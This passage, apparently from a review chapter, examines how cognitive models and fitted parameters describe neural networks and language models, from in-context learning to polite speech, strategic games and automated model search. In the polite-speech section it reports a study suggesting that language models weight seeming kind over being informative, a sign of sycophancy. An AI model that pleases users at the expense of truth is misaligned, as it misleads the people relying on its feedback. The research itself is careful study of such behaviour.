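The prior favors simpler predictors. A predictor's prior probability is proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the length of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compressing each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compressors and taking the smallest result. The memorizing predictor must store every urn, so its K grows with D. The penalty ΔK is ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

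Only α, β and γ are free parameters. They set how quickly the value of further training declines, how strongly complexity counts, and how much evidence training provides.

Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.05 and the penalty ΔK = 10. The table uses the predictions of 0.82 and 0.60 from the urn example to show how the weighting shifts.

| Training steps N | Evidence | η | Weight on memorizing | Predicted P(red) |
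|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | .007 | .60 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 0 | .50 | .71 |
| 90,000 | 15 | 5 | .993 | .82 |

The simpler predictor is favored early in training, and the memorizing predictor is favored later because its loss is lower. Adding urns raises the penalty for complexity. If the penalty doubles to 20, the two predictors become equally favored at 160,000 steps instead of 40,000. The loss gap ΔL also shrinks when there are so many urns that the two predictors nearly agree, which delays memorization further.

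### How well the formula predicts behavior

Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks with up to 4,096 urns, equations or items, mostly for 100,000 steps. They fitted the three parameters to the networks' predictions at 80% of the combinations of training length and task diversity, and kept the other 20% for checking. They repeated this for 72 settings, varying the network's width, the length of the prompt and the complexity of the task.

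The earlier paper *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) described a network's behavior as a mixture of four algorithms and fitted the mixture separately for each condition. Wurgaft and colleagues calculate that this approach would need many more parameters, over 900 in many of their settings, and it could not predict conditions it had not been fitted to.

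The three-parameter formula matched the networks' predictions closely, although the measure differs between tasks:

| Task | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation of w with the network's position between M and G |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | .97 (rank correlation) | .99 |
| Linear regression | .97 (R²) | .99 |
| Classification | .92 (agreement) | .98 |

The second column is of limited use because any weighting of M and G fits where the two nearly agree. The third column is a better test because it compares the fitted weight with how close the network's output is to each predictor, a comparison the fitting procedure did not use.

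The formula can be used without the network's weights, but it requires a complete list of the training tasks, which nobody has for a commercial language model. It also doesn't cover the start of training, because Wurgaft and colleagues exclude the period before some mixture of M and G describes the network reasonably well. They chose the cutoff by judgment.

They also adjusted one measure by hand. In three classification settings, the networks memorized small sets of items more readily than the formula predicted, because the compressed code for memorizing a few items was about as long as the code for copying from the prompt. Multiplying the size of the generalizing code by five removed most of the mismatch. The need for this correction suggests that the formula does not yet reliably measure what is simple for a Transformer.

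### Predictions that could have failed

The riskiest prediction concerns when a network switches from generalizing to memorizing. Setting η to zero gives the switching time:

N* = (ΔK / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

According to the formula, this time should grow more than proportionally with the number of urns. To test this, Wurgaft and colleagues trained one network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million. The switching times did grow this way and mostly matched the formula, but at the last two points memorization advanced more slowly than predicted. The learning rate in this experiment also fell during training. With a constant rate, networks often stopped partway between the two predictors instead of memorizing fully, as the formula predicts.

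The formula's second prediction is that networks drift slowly toward memorizing as training continues. This contradicted earlier work by Raventós and colleagues, who had concluded that with enough tasks, longer training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor. In linear regression with 256 or 512 equations, the networks moved closer to both predictors, but faster toward the memorizing one, so both descriptions are accurate for the training lengths tested.

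The prediction that behavior changes abruptly near the switch is a weaker test. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the abruptness on S-shaped curves they had fitted to the data, and such curves always have a steep middle.

New urns would test the formula more strictly. The weight w depends on what the network was trained on and for how long, but not on the current prompt. The earlier sequence with 60 reds in 100 draws is trillions of times more probable under the generalizing predictor than under one limited to the 90% and 10% urns. A network that also weighted its strategies by how well they fit the prompt would stop using the memorizing one here, but the formula would leave w unchanged. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only sequences from the training tasks, and they describe new tasks as an important next step.

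### Does the network contain two predictors?

A network's predictions can fit the weighted average even if the network doesn't contain two separate predictors. A single computation that counts colors and then shifts the estimate toward the nearest training urn could also give a probability of 0.71 for red. Wurgaft and colleagues say they don't explain how a network weights the two solutions internally. Park and colleagues had earlier presented some internal evidence for their four algorithms, but they called that evidence preliminary.

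In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found two strategies that share parts. They trained a two-layer Transformer to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt included two labeled examples, one of them from the same class as the character to be labeled. To see which strategy dominated, they swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training the network followed the swapped labels, and later it gave the label it had learned in training.

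The late strategy relied on the prompt as well as on memorization. The network gave the learned label only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt, and otherwise performed barely above chance. A mixture of one predictor that ignores the prompt and another that ignores the training labels would not capture this combination.

Singh and colleagues then took versions of the network from earlier in training and replaced their second layer with the one from the end of training. This barely changed the behavior of versions from after the initial phase, so the switch in strategy must have come from the first layer. The second layer served both strategies and helped the early strategy develop, because a network that had trouble learning from the prompt alone learned quickly once it was given the finished second layer.

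*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for separate mechanisms. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on sequences from K *Markov chains*, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before it. To generalize, the network used an *induction head*, which finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and uses what followed them to predict the next symbol. To memorize, it averaged information about all neighboring pairs of symbols into one summary of the sequence, which later parts of the network used to retrieve the right chain. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the summary of a sequence from chain A with one from chain B, which made the memorizing network predict the next symbol according to chain B.

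Their results also suggest a different reason for the switch between strategies. With fewer than about 94 chains, networks memorized without first learning the better form of generalizing, which uses pairs of symbols. Near 94 chains, some networks soon learned to generalize this way and others still had not after 50,000 steps, although they differed only in their random seed. A formula that depends only on training length and task diversity would give all these networks the same weight.

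Gibson and colleagues explain the split as a race in which the mechanism that starts working first suppresses the other. They tested this by slowing the learning of the generalizing mechanism without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold of 94 roughly doubled. The trade-off that Wurgaft and colleagues describe would not have predicted this shift, because the loss and complexity of the two strategies had not changed. The two accounts also differ on very diverse training. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implies that the network eventually memorizes whenever memorizing has the lower loss. Gibson and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from networks trained on fewer chains, that above about 7,000 chains the network never memorizes, because it can't store and retrieve so many.

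Even here, the behavior does not identify the mechanism. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that could only average pairs into a summary. It generalized almost perfectly without an induction head when it was trained on enough chains and the summary was large enough. They also prevented the second layer of the full Transformer from forming an induction head. The Transformer still went through both memorizing and generalizing phases, provided its internal representation was large enough.

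## What do fitted parameters show about how language models decide?

Most of the studies so far compare several models to find the one that best describes a network. Researchers can also fit one model to many networks and compare the parameters. If the reward-learning model fits one subject with a learning rate of 0.1 and another with 0.6, researchers would naturally conclude that recent outcomes influence the second subject more. Psychologists often treat such parameters as traits. Some researchers now do the same with language models, describing them as stubborn, forgetful or eager to please.

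Reading parameters this way takes more evidence than choosing a model does. One requirement is that fitting can recover the parameter's true value. Researchers test this *parameter recovery* much as they test model recovery, by simulating choices with known parameter values and checking whether the fit returns them. Parameter recovery can fail even when the model is correct. For example, a learner with a sensitivity of 0 chooses at random whatever its learning rate, so every learning rate fits its choices equally well.

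A parameter should also change when the part of the task it corresponds to changes, and stay roughly the same when other parts change. For example, a memory parameter should depend on how much the subject has to remember, not on the letters that label the options. Recovery tests can't show this, because the cognitive model itself generates the simulated choices.

### Memory and evidence in a button game

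Guiomar and colleagues used fitted parameters to explain why language models do better at a button game when they reason for longer. Players sample four buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then name the one that shows red more often than the others. Only the final answer counts. Up to three buttons are unavailable in each round, so players can't always press their favorite. The researchers collected 100 games from each of 46 people. They also tested language models under 36 conditions, which included eight models at both low and high reasoning effort.

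An ideal player adds up the evidence for each button. Red is 1.8 times as likely from the odd button as from an ordinary one (90% against 50%), and green is 0.2 times as likely (10% against 50%). The player in the fitted model adds up the logarithms of these ratios, but a *memory* parameter can reduce the weight of some rounds. When this parameter is 0, all rounds count equally. Positive values make the player forgetful, so older rounds count less, and negative values make it stubborn, so later rounds count less.

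Another parameter, *sharpness*, works like the sensitivity β in the softmax rule. It multiplies the remembered evidence and so sets how strictly the final answer follows that evidence. The remaining parameters describe how strongly the evidence guides sampling, which letters the player prefers, how often it repeats its last pick and how well it avoids unavailable buttons.

The table applies the fitted values for gpt-oss-20b to a short game in which button A shows red, red and then green. It leaves out the letter preferences.

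| Player | Memory | Sharpness | Weights of the three rounds | A's lead over each other button (log-odds) | P(names A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian probabilities | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −0.43 | .18 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | −2.34 | 0.25 | 1, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.63 | .28 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | −0.05 | 1.60 | 1, 0.95, 0.91 | −0.32 | .17 |

At low effort, the first red gets nearly all the weight, so the fitted model still favors A after the green. The low sharpness makes its answer close to a random guess, which would name A 25% of the time. At high effort, the green correctly outweighs the two reds.

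The ideal player finds the odd button in 67.8% of games. People found it in about 61%, and the eight models at high effort did about as well on average, but the models made different mistakes. Guiomar and colleagues measured how much each player lost by taking poor samples and how much by drawing the wrong conclusion from them. People lost 1.5 percentage points through poor sampling and 5.8 through wrong conclusions, while the high-effort models lost 5.1 and 2.9.

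Higher effort mainly improved the conclusions, reducing the loss from them by 10.9 points, compared with 3.0 for sampling. In the fitted models, memory generally moved closer to 0 and sharpness rose. Training on human choices did not have the same effect. Two Centaur models, Llama models fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, played near chance and had parameters far from those of people.

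### How far these parameters can be trusted

Guiomar and colleagues report that they could recover the parameters from simulated games, except that memory is hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random. The smaller Centaur model has a sharpness of 0.006, which multiplies the remembered evidence, so its memory value of 0.60 has almost no effect on its final answers. Only its sampling choices can help estimate that value.

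To see what each parameter does, the researchers changed one at a time in the model fitted to the ideal player. Lowering sharpness raised the loss from wrong conclusions by 39 points but did not affect the loss from sampling. Weakening the influence of evidence on sampling raised only the sampling loss, by 7 points. Making memory stubborn or forgetful raised both losses.

These simulations show that the parameters have different effects in the cognitive model. They don't show that a language model has a separate tendency for each parameter, because the researchers did not change the task in a way that should affect only one parameter. Raising the reasoning effort shifted several parameters at once. A more direct test would include running totals of reds and greens for every button in each prompt. If the memory parameter measures memory, it should then move toward 0, while the letter preferences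 should stay about the same.

Even recoverable parameters can mislead when read one at a time. The *sampling gain*, which sets how strongly evidence guides sampling, fell from 2.04 to 0.45 when gpt-oss-20b went from low to high reasoning effort. The gain multiplies the remembered evidence, and a stubborn memory never accumulates much. After ten reds in a row from one button, that button's lead in memory is only 0.65 at low effort, compared with 4.8 at high effort. On the last pick of an 11-round game, multiplying these leads by the gain gives 1.3 and 2.1, so the evidence has more influence at high effort despite the lower gain. Of the 36 conditions, the three with the highest gains are also the three with the most stubborn memories.

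In 11 of the 36 conditions, the fitted tendency to repeat the last pick was 0.05, the lowest value the procedure allowed. A language model that tended to switch away from its last pick would get the same value as one with no tendency either way. The human parameters come from a single fit to all 4,600 games. Individual success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%, so these parameters may not describe any particular person well.

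### The same choices with different sensitivities

Two choosers can respond identically to a change in context and still differ in what they care about. Suppose each chooses between a standard product and a premium one, and the premium option's lead is

lead = (weight on quality × extra quality) − (weight on price × extra price)

The softmax rule turns this lead into a probability. If the premium option is 2 units higher in both quality and price, and both choosers give quality a weight of 1 and price a weight of 1.5, the lead is −1 and each picks the premium option 27% of the time. Both are then told to think of the purchase as a treat. One chooser puts more weight on quality and less on price. The other keeps the same weights but adds a fixed bonus to the premium option.

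| Effect of the treat cue | Premium choices, no cue | With the cue | With the cue and twice the extra price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights change to 1.5 for quality and 1 for price | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| Fixed bonus of 2 for the premium option | 27% | 73% | 12% |

At the original price, no number of choices can tell the two apart. Changing the price reveals the difference.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* describes a large experiment of this kind. It tested a theory by Bordalo and colleagues that people first use context to categorize a purchase, for example as a treat or a routine expense, and that the category then changes how much weight they give to attributes such as quality and price. People who think of jam as a luxury should care more about its quality, relative to its price, than people who think of it as a staple.

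The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe 100 products at five quality levels and to write five kinds of paired cue, such as paying with a gift card versus paying from a checking account. They then varied the premium option's price, up to twice the original, and its described quality. These variations produced 140,800 questions.

All 12 language models chose the premium option more often with the treat cues than with the routine ones, and on average more than twice as often. That is the direction the theory predicts for people. For the ten models that provided token probabilities, the researchers then estimated the sensitivities with a regression. For price, it has the form

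log-odds of premium = a × cue + b × ln(price) + c × cue × ln(price) + adjustments

Here the cue is 1 for a treat and 0 for a routine purchase, and the price is a multiple of the premium option's original price. The adjustments cover the pair of products, the kind of cue and the order of the options. The coefficient a is the cue's effect at the original price, and this effect is the same for both choosers in the example. The coefficient c is the change in price sensitivity, and this change is zero for the chooser with the fixed bonus. A second regression does the same for quality.

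Ten models and five kinds of cue give 50 combinations. The treat cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts, in only 26% of them. Both sensitivities moved the wrong way in 12%, and only one moved as predicted in the remaining 62%. If the direction of each change were an independent coin toss, both would match the theory 25% of the time, so the theory did no better than chance here.

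All the models preferred lower prices and higher quality with both kinds of cue, so their choices were not erratic. Doubling the premium option's relative price reduced premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised them by 44 points. The researchers estimated these sensitivities precisely and got similar results with other forms of the regression.

The changes depended heavily on the cue. Six of the ten models showed the predicted pattern when the shop page was curated rather than sorted by price, but none showed it when the reason for shopping was curiosity or an upgrade rather than replacing a worn-out item. A price weight estimated with one kind of cue is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will respond to another.

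Reasoning helped only when the cue came close to stating what to focus on. One cue described a shopper thinking about the experience of using the product, and its counterpart described one thinking about completing the purchase. With this pair, four Qwen 3 models all showed the predicted pattern when they reasoned before answering. With the other cues, the effect of reasoning was inconsistent.

The theory's account of categorization matched the results better. The researchers showed seven of the models eight example shopping problems before asking an ordinary question without a cue. When all eight examples were treats instead of routine purchases, the share of premium choices rose from 49% to 74%. The researchers acknowledge that other theories could predict this too. They did not ask people the same questions, and instead took their predictions from the theory and earlier experiments. The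 results count against this theory as an account of the language models, but the contrast with people depends on the theory being right about people.

### A model of polite speech

Another way to check what a parameter means is to give people and language models the same instruction. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, using a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues developed for people. In the task, someone asks a speaker for an opinion on, say, a cake they baked. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars, and the language model picks one of eight phrases, such as "terrible" or "not amazing".

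The cognitive model starts with a listener who takes each phrase literally and infers how many stars the speaker has in mind. A simple speaker scores each phrase on how well it informs this listener and how good it will make the listener feel:

score = φ × ln(probability the listener gives to the true opinion) + (1 − φ) × (average number of stars the listener infers)

At φ = 1 the speaker cares only about informing, and at φ = 0 only about kindness. The table uses invented numbers for a cake that deserves one star.

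| Phrase | Listener's probability of one star | Average stars inferred | Score at φ = .9 | Score at φ = .5 | Score at φ = .1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | .80 | 1.2 | −0.08 | 0.49 | 1.06 |
| "not amazing" | .25 | 2.5 | −1.00 | 0.56 | 2.11 |
| "good" | .02 | 4.0 | −3.12 | 0.04 | 3.21 |

The frank speaker prefers "terrible" and the kind speaker prefers "good". The speaker who cares about both frankness and kindness slightly prefers "not amazing", which is vague enough to be gentle without being false. Yoon and colleagues found that people who try to be both informative and kind use more such indirect phrases to describe bad work.

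The full model adds a more sophisticated listener, who hears "not amazing" and infers both the speaker's opinion and how much the speaker cares about kindness. The speaker anticipates this and therefore has three weights: one for informing, one for kindness and one for making a certain impression. In this model, φ describes the impression the speaker wants to make, from kind (low φ) to informative (high φ).

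The parameter φ affects the choice of phrase only through the weight on impressions, so when that weight is close to zero, the choices contain almost no information about φ. The same problem arises when estimating the memory of a player who ignores the evidence. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters of such a complex model may be hard to estimate reliably.

They also asked each language model which phrases fit which numbers of stars, and used the answers in the fit. Without this step, a network that counts a two-star cake as "good" could look kinder than one that uses the word more strictly.

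### Kindness, or the appearance of kindness

Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, a small reasoning budget and a larger one. Without any instruction about goals, φ was about 0.23 higher with the small budget than with no reasoning, and it was no higher with the larger budget. Part of this difference may have come from the choice of models, because the OpenAI and Google versions without reasoning were different models, such as GPT-4o instead of o4-mini.

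The researchers also told the models to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. Telling them to be informative raised φ and the weight on informing, much as it should. Telling them to make the listener feel good lowered both parameters, but otherwise it mainly raised the weight on impressions rather than the weight on kindness.

In the human data, by contrast, the weight on kindness changed with the goal as expected, and the weight on impressions was lowest when people tried to be kind (0.44, compared with 0.62 when they tried to be informative). The weight on informing followed a similar pattern in people and language models, but the other two weights did not. So a parameter that tracks a speaker's kindness in people may not track it in a language model.

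Murthy and colleagues suggest that the models' pattern is a sign of *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. The fitted parameters give weight to seeming kind but little to informing the listener or actually being kind. However, the pattern appeared when the researchers had told the models to put the listener's feelings ahead of informative feedback. They propose testing their hypothesis on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic. A comparison with models that flatter users without being asked would also help.

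The fitted parameters carry information, but individual weights could still be wrong. On held-out data, the parameters had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. A set with one badly wrong weight could still have a lower average error than random parameters.

Training experiments provide better evidence that the fitted weights measure what they are meant to. Murthy and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two collections of preferred answers, one emphasizing truthfulness and following instructions and the other emphasizing helpfulness and harmlessness. As expected, the first collection produced a higher weight on informing in both models. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and Qwen and Llama still differed at the end, whichever collection they were trained on.

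### Reasoning about an opponent

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked whether parameters that predict people's behavior also predict that of language models. *Mentalization* means working out what others believe and intend. In their *inspection game*, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does better to work if the employer inspects and to shirk otherwise. A computer program played the employer for 150 rounds against each of 67 people and at least 49 copies of each language model.

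The researchers fitted three learning models, along with a baseline that works at a fixed rate. The simplest is a form of the reward-learning model. In *fictitious play*, the employee estimates the probability that the employer won't inspect and adjusts it after each round. *Influence play* adds the employee's influence on the employer:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (employer's action − old estimate) + κ × (employee's action − what the employer expected)

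The employer's action counts as 1 for not inspecting, and the employee's as 1 for working. The *second-order weight* κ sets how much the employee takes account of the employer's reaction. Suppose the estimate is 0.5, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.1, and the employer inspects while the employee works. The first adjustment lowers the estimate to 0.35. The second raises it, because an employer who sees more work than expected has less reason to inspect next time. According to the model, the employer had expected the employee to work with a probability of only 0.2, so the second adjustment adds 0.1 × 0.8, and the new estimate is 0.43.

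Some of the language models also played games in which the prompt asked them to predict the employer's choice first. Sohail and colleagues checked the best-fitting model for each group by using it to simulate whole games and comparing these with the real games.

| Group | Best-fitting model | Rounds worked: real | Simulated | Rounds with a switch: real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 34% | 35% | 46% | 48% |
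| DeepSeek | Reward learning | 1% | 66% | 0.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reward learning | 5% | 59% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Influence play | 47% | 44% | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% | 32% | 53% | 43% |

With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked in nearly every round. The reward-learning model scored best in the comparison because it predicted each choice well from the real choices before it. But when it simulated a whole game from its own choices, it chose to work rather than shirk more than half the time. Its learning rate therefore reveals little about how the two language models play.

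When the prompt asked for a prediction of the opponent's choice, the best-fitting strategy changed to influence play for GPT-4.1 and to fictitious play for DeepSeek. Sohail and colleagues interpret this as more sophisticated reasoning. But a formula that includes a prediction of the opponent would be expected to fit better when the prompt tells the language model to make one. Influence play also fitted Gemini 2.0 Flash best with this prompt, although Gemini predicted the employer's choices less accurately than a coin toss would, so a good fit to influence play does not mean that a language model understands its opponent well.

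The researchers faced a similar question in a rock-paper-scissors experiment, where they used a cognitive model called CHASE to estimate what each player believed about the opponent's sophistication. For GPT-5, CHASE and a simpler model fitted the choices about equally well, and the simpler model won the comparison only because it has fewer parameters. Players whose estimated beliefs were right more often did not score significantly higher in any group. The beliefs may still be real, but GPT-5's choices don't support the model that includes them over the simpler one.

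### When the participants hardly differ

Sohail and colleagues could check what the inspection-game parameters mean in people by comparing individuals. They expected people with a higher κ to switch between working and shirking more often and to earn more, and people with a higher η to follow the employer's last move more closely. All three relationships held clearly among the 67 people.

The relationships were weaker and only partly present among the language models, mainly because copies of one model hardly differ. They share the same weights and instructions, and the researchers set the temperature to 0 for every model except GPT-5. The estimated variation between copies was close to zero in every group. Fifty copies with nearly the same κ reveal little about whether κ predicts switching, just as 50 people of the same height would reveal little about whether taller people weigh more.

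Some of the relationships were statistically significant in individual groups. Sohail and colleagues attribute this to the small variation in the estimates and interpret the relationships only for people. The lack of variation had already made fitting difficult, because the settings that worked for people gave unstable results for the language models.

The test was therefore uninformative for language models and doesn't show that κ is meaningless for them. In the simulated games, GPT-5 worked in 34% of rounds, the same share as people, and influence play fitted both best. But the fitted model predicted that GPT-5 would switch in 43% of rounds, and GPT-5 switched in 53%. Switching is the behavior that κ predicts in people, so the parameter leaves out something about how GPT-5 plays.

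Researchers can create the missing variation by changing the experiment. The prompts showed the last ten rounds, but they could show more or fewer, or the model could play against an employer that reacts more strongly to what the employee does. If κ measures reasoning about the employer's reactions, it should rise when the employer is more reactive, and switching should change with it. Raising the temperature would also make the copies differ, but mostly in how randomly they choose.

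## Can the cognitive model itself be found by automated search?

Comparing cognitive models can only identify the best of those already written down. Researchers wrote most of the models described so far to explain human behavior, so these probably don't include strategies that no person uses. Researchers now use language models to write candidate models as short computer programs, which lets a search try many more than a person would write by hand.

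### Propose, fit, score and revise

*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) describes GeCCo, a system that works in rounds. In each round, a language model receives a prompt with a description of the task, some participants' choices and a code template, and writes three programs that each compute the probability of a participant's choices. GeCCo fits each program's parameters to a second group's choices and calculates the program's BIC. The next prompt also includes the code of the best program so far and a request for a better one. After ten rounds, the researchers compare the best program with the best published model on a third group.

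One test used Hilbig and Moshagen's data on cue-based choice. The winning program computes a weighted sum of the cues. Each cue's weight is its validity, multiplied by a discount factor once for every cue above it in the list. With validities of .90, .80, .70 and .60 and a discount of 1, the weights equal the validities, as in a weighted additive strategy. With a discount of 0.3, the weights are .90, .24, .06 and .02, so the first cue outweighs the rest combined and the program behaves like take-the-best. Its average BIC was 39.4, compared with 52.0 for the best published model, which has four fitted weights instead of one discount factor.

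A program can also score well by using information it shouldn't have, such as the choice it is supposed to predict or the outcomes of later trials (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026, *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*). The paper's system, DisCo, scrambles the later data and rejects any program whose predictions change. It also prunes parameters that duplicate one another. With both safeguards off, one search reached an average BIC of 158 instead of 221, but the results varied widely between runs and 17.8% of the accepted programs gave different outputs for the same input. Kwon and colleagues also ran GeCCo on three tasks, and its final program was valid in only three of five runs on each.

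DisCo also removes parameters that hardly vary between participants, because such parameters can't describe individual differences. This criterion makes sense for people, but copies of one language model hardly differ, so it could remove a parameter that describes the model's strategy well.

### Programs for rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can exploit a player who picks among the three moves at random with equal probability, but that player can't exploit anyone else either. Winning consistently requires finding a pattern in the opponent's moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to compare how people and language models look for such patterns.

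The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in games of 300 rounds. Their opponents were 15 bots. Seven bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats their own last move. The other eight counted patterns in the player's moves and always countered the move they predicted. Players gained 3 points for a win and lost 1 for a loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games against every bot, making 90,000 choices per model. For every choice, the prompt listed all the earlier rounds.

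The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and found the bots' patterns sooner. People who kept playing against the fixed-rule bots eventually reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, to search for a program that predicts each player's next move. The search started from a program that gives every move a probability of one third. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve fitted up to ten parameters for each new version. It scored each version on how well it predicted games left out of the fit and on how simple its code was, counted in operations and variables. The search used half of the games, and the researchers kept the other half for the final evaluation.

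They compared the best programs with three baselines. The weakest was random play. The second was a learning model from behavioral game theory, which they extended to keep separate values for every possible history of the last two rounds. AlphaEvolve's programs predicted all five data sets better than this model did. The third was a recurrent neural network, which can pick up almost any pattern but is hard to interpret. The programs predicted people and GPT OSS 120B as well as the network did, and predicted the other three models better. The network's accuracy is therefore not a reliable upper limit on how predictable the players are, and the programs may have missed patterns too.

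The best-scoring programs were long, so Wang and colleagues analyzed the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best. The score is roughly the probability that a program assigns to a typical choice, so random play scores 0.333. If the best program scores 0.490, they take the simplest one above 0.485. Over 45,000 choices, that difference adds up to about 460 points of log-likelihood, and BIC would strongly favor the more complex program. The rule gives up some predictive detail for a program that people can read.

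All five selected programs learn how well each move pays and keep counts of the opponent's moves. The table shows how they differ.

| Feature of the program | People | GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Each opponent move | Each opponent move | Each opponent move, given the one before | Each opponent move, given the two before |
| Number of learned move values | 27 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
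| Updates the values of moves not played | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move equally often, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one. Counting what follows each move shows that paper comes after rock, so the best reply after the bot plays rock is scissors. If the bot plays each move twice before moving to the next, rock and paper follow rock equally often, and predicting the next move requires counting what follows each pair of moves. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 win more than people because they keep more complex models of their opponents.

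### How much the programs show

The evidence for differences among the three strongest players is weak. Wang and colleagues tested every program on every data set, refitting its parameters each time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's games, the programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 did as well as its own. The gap was 0.005 on Flash's games and 0.017 on GPT 5.1's. Under the selection rule, a gap of 0.005 is negligible, so one program is clearly better only on GPT 5.1's games. Even this gap may not come from the GPT 5.1 program's longer memory for the opponent's moves, because the programs differ in other ways. For example, the Gemini programs, unlike the GPT 5.1 program, tend to repeat the player's last move. Shortening the memory in the GPT 5.1 program and refitting it would show how much the memory contributes.

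The evidence that language models differ from people is stronger. The human program predicted every language model's games significantly worse than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs predicted people worse than the human program did. People's strategy is less certain, because the interpretation of the human program depends on a fitted rate that sets how much extra weight its tally gives to recent moves. At a low rate, the tally approximates how often the opponent plays each move. At a rate of 1, it contains only the opponent's last move, and the program then values its options according to what both players did last, much as the Gemini programs do.

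The results against the bots also cast doubt on whether the size of the opponent model explains the higher win rates. The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 outperformed people especially against two bots that chose their next move based on their own last move and whether they had won, lost or tied. That outcome depends on both players' moves, but the opponent models in the table count only the opponent's, so they can't fully represent these rules. The tables of move values can, because they take the player's own last move into account. The strongest players' programs also update the values of moves they didn't play, which speeds up learning, while the human program doesn't. That difference could explain the higher win rates just as well as the size of the opponent model.

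Two features of the study could make people look simpler than they are. Most people played only one game, so Wang and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone, and a simple program may be the best summary of many different strategies. The prompt also told the language models to consider the opponent's strategy, which may have encouraged the kind of play that the programs describe.

The search may also favor human strategies. In the prompt they print, Wang and colleagues ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for "candidate models of human behavior" and tell it to draw on the scientific literature. They found value learning and opponent modeling in most of the programs that fitted well, so neither is limited to the programs they selected. But one language model wrote all those programs, and these ideas may be common only because it proposed them often.

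Wang and colleagues checked the programs by replaying real games and sampling one move at a time, and the resulting win rates were close to the real ones. This test is easier than having a program play a whole game from its own choices. The reward-learning model failed that harder test for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game. Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses and do not claim that they are the players' true mechanisms.

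### Can a search find a known strategy?

Researchers can test model recovery for automated search too by leaving the true strategy out of the starting models. Jagadish and colleagues did this with AutoCog, which also designs its own experiments. In each cycle, language models defend two rival theories and propose test items that would help distinguish them. AutoCog then collects new choices and revises the weaker theory.

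When AutoCog was given error-free choices made by take-the-best, equal weights or weighted additive, the better of its two final theories predicted the choices about as accurately as the true strategy did. It also recovered some odd strategies within five cycles, such as alternating between the options. It needed up to 20 cycles to get close to the choices of a strategy that used only one cue and one that chose against what most strategies recommend. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that the language models used in the search are biased toward mechanisms common in their training data. This bias matters most when the subject is itself a language model, because the search is then meant to find strategies that are missing from the literature on people.

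A search can also find too many models that fit. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that could explain individual wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For every wrong answer, a language model edited a few lines of the correct program, and the researchers kept the versions that produced the same wrong grid. They reproduced 49% of people's errors and 51% to 63% of the errors made by two language models, one of which was tested at three levels of reasoning effort.

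LeGris and colleagues found a median of two programs for each human error they could reproduce. Suppose a puzzle requires turning each dot into a three-by-three square of a new color, and someone leaves the center in its old color. The person may have recolored only the background cells, or may have drawn the outline and skipped the step that fills it in, and both programs produce the same grid. To test how often the search finds the right program, the researchers created 148 errors from programs they knew. With enough edits allowed, the search found a matching program for all but one error, but it was the original program only about two-thirds of the time.

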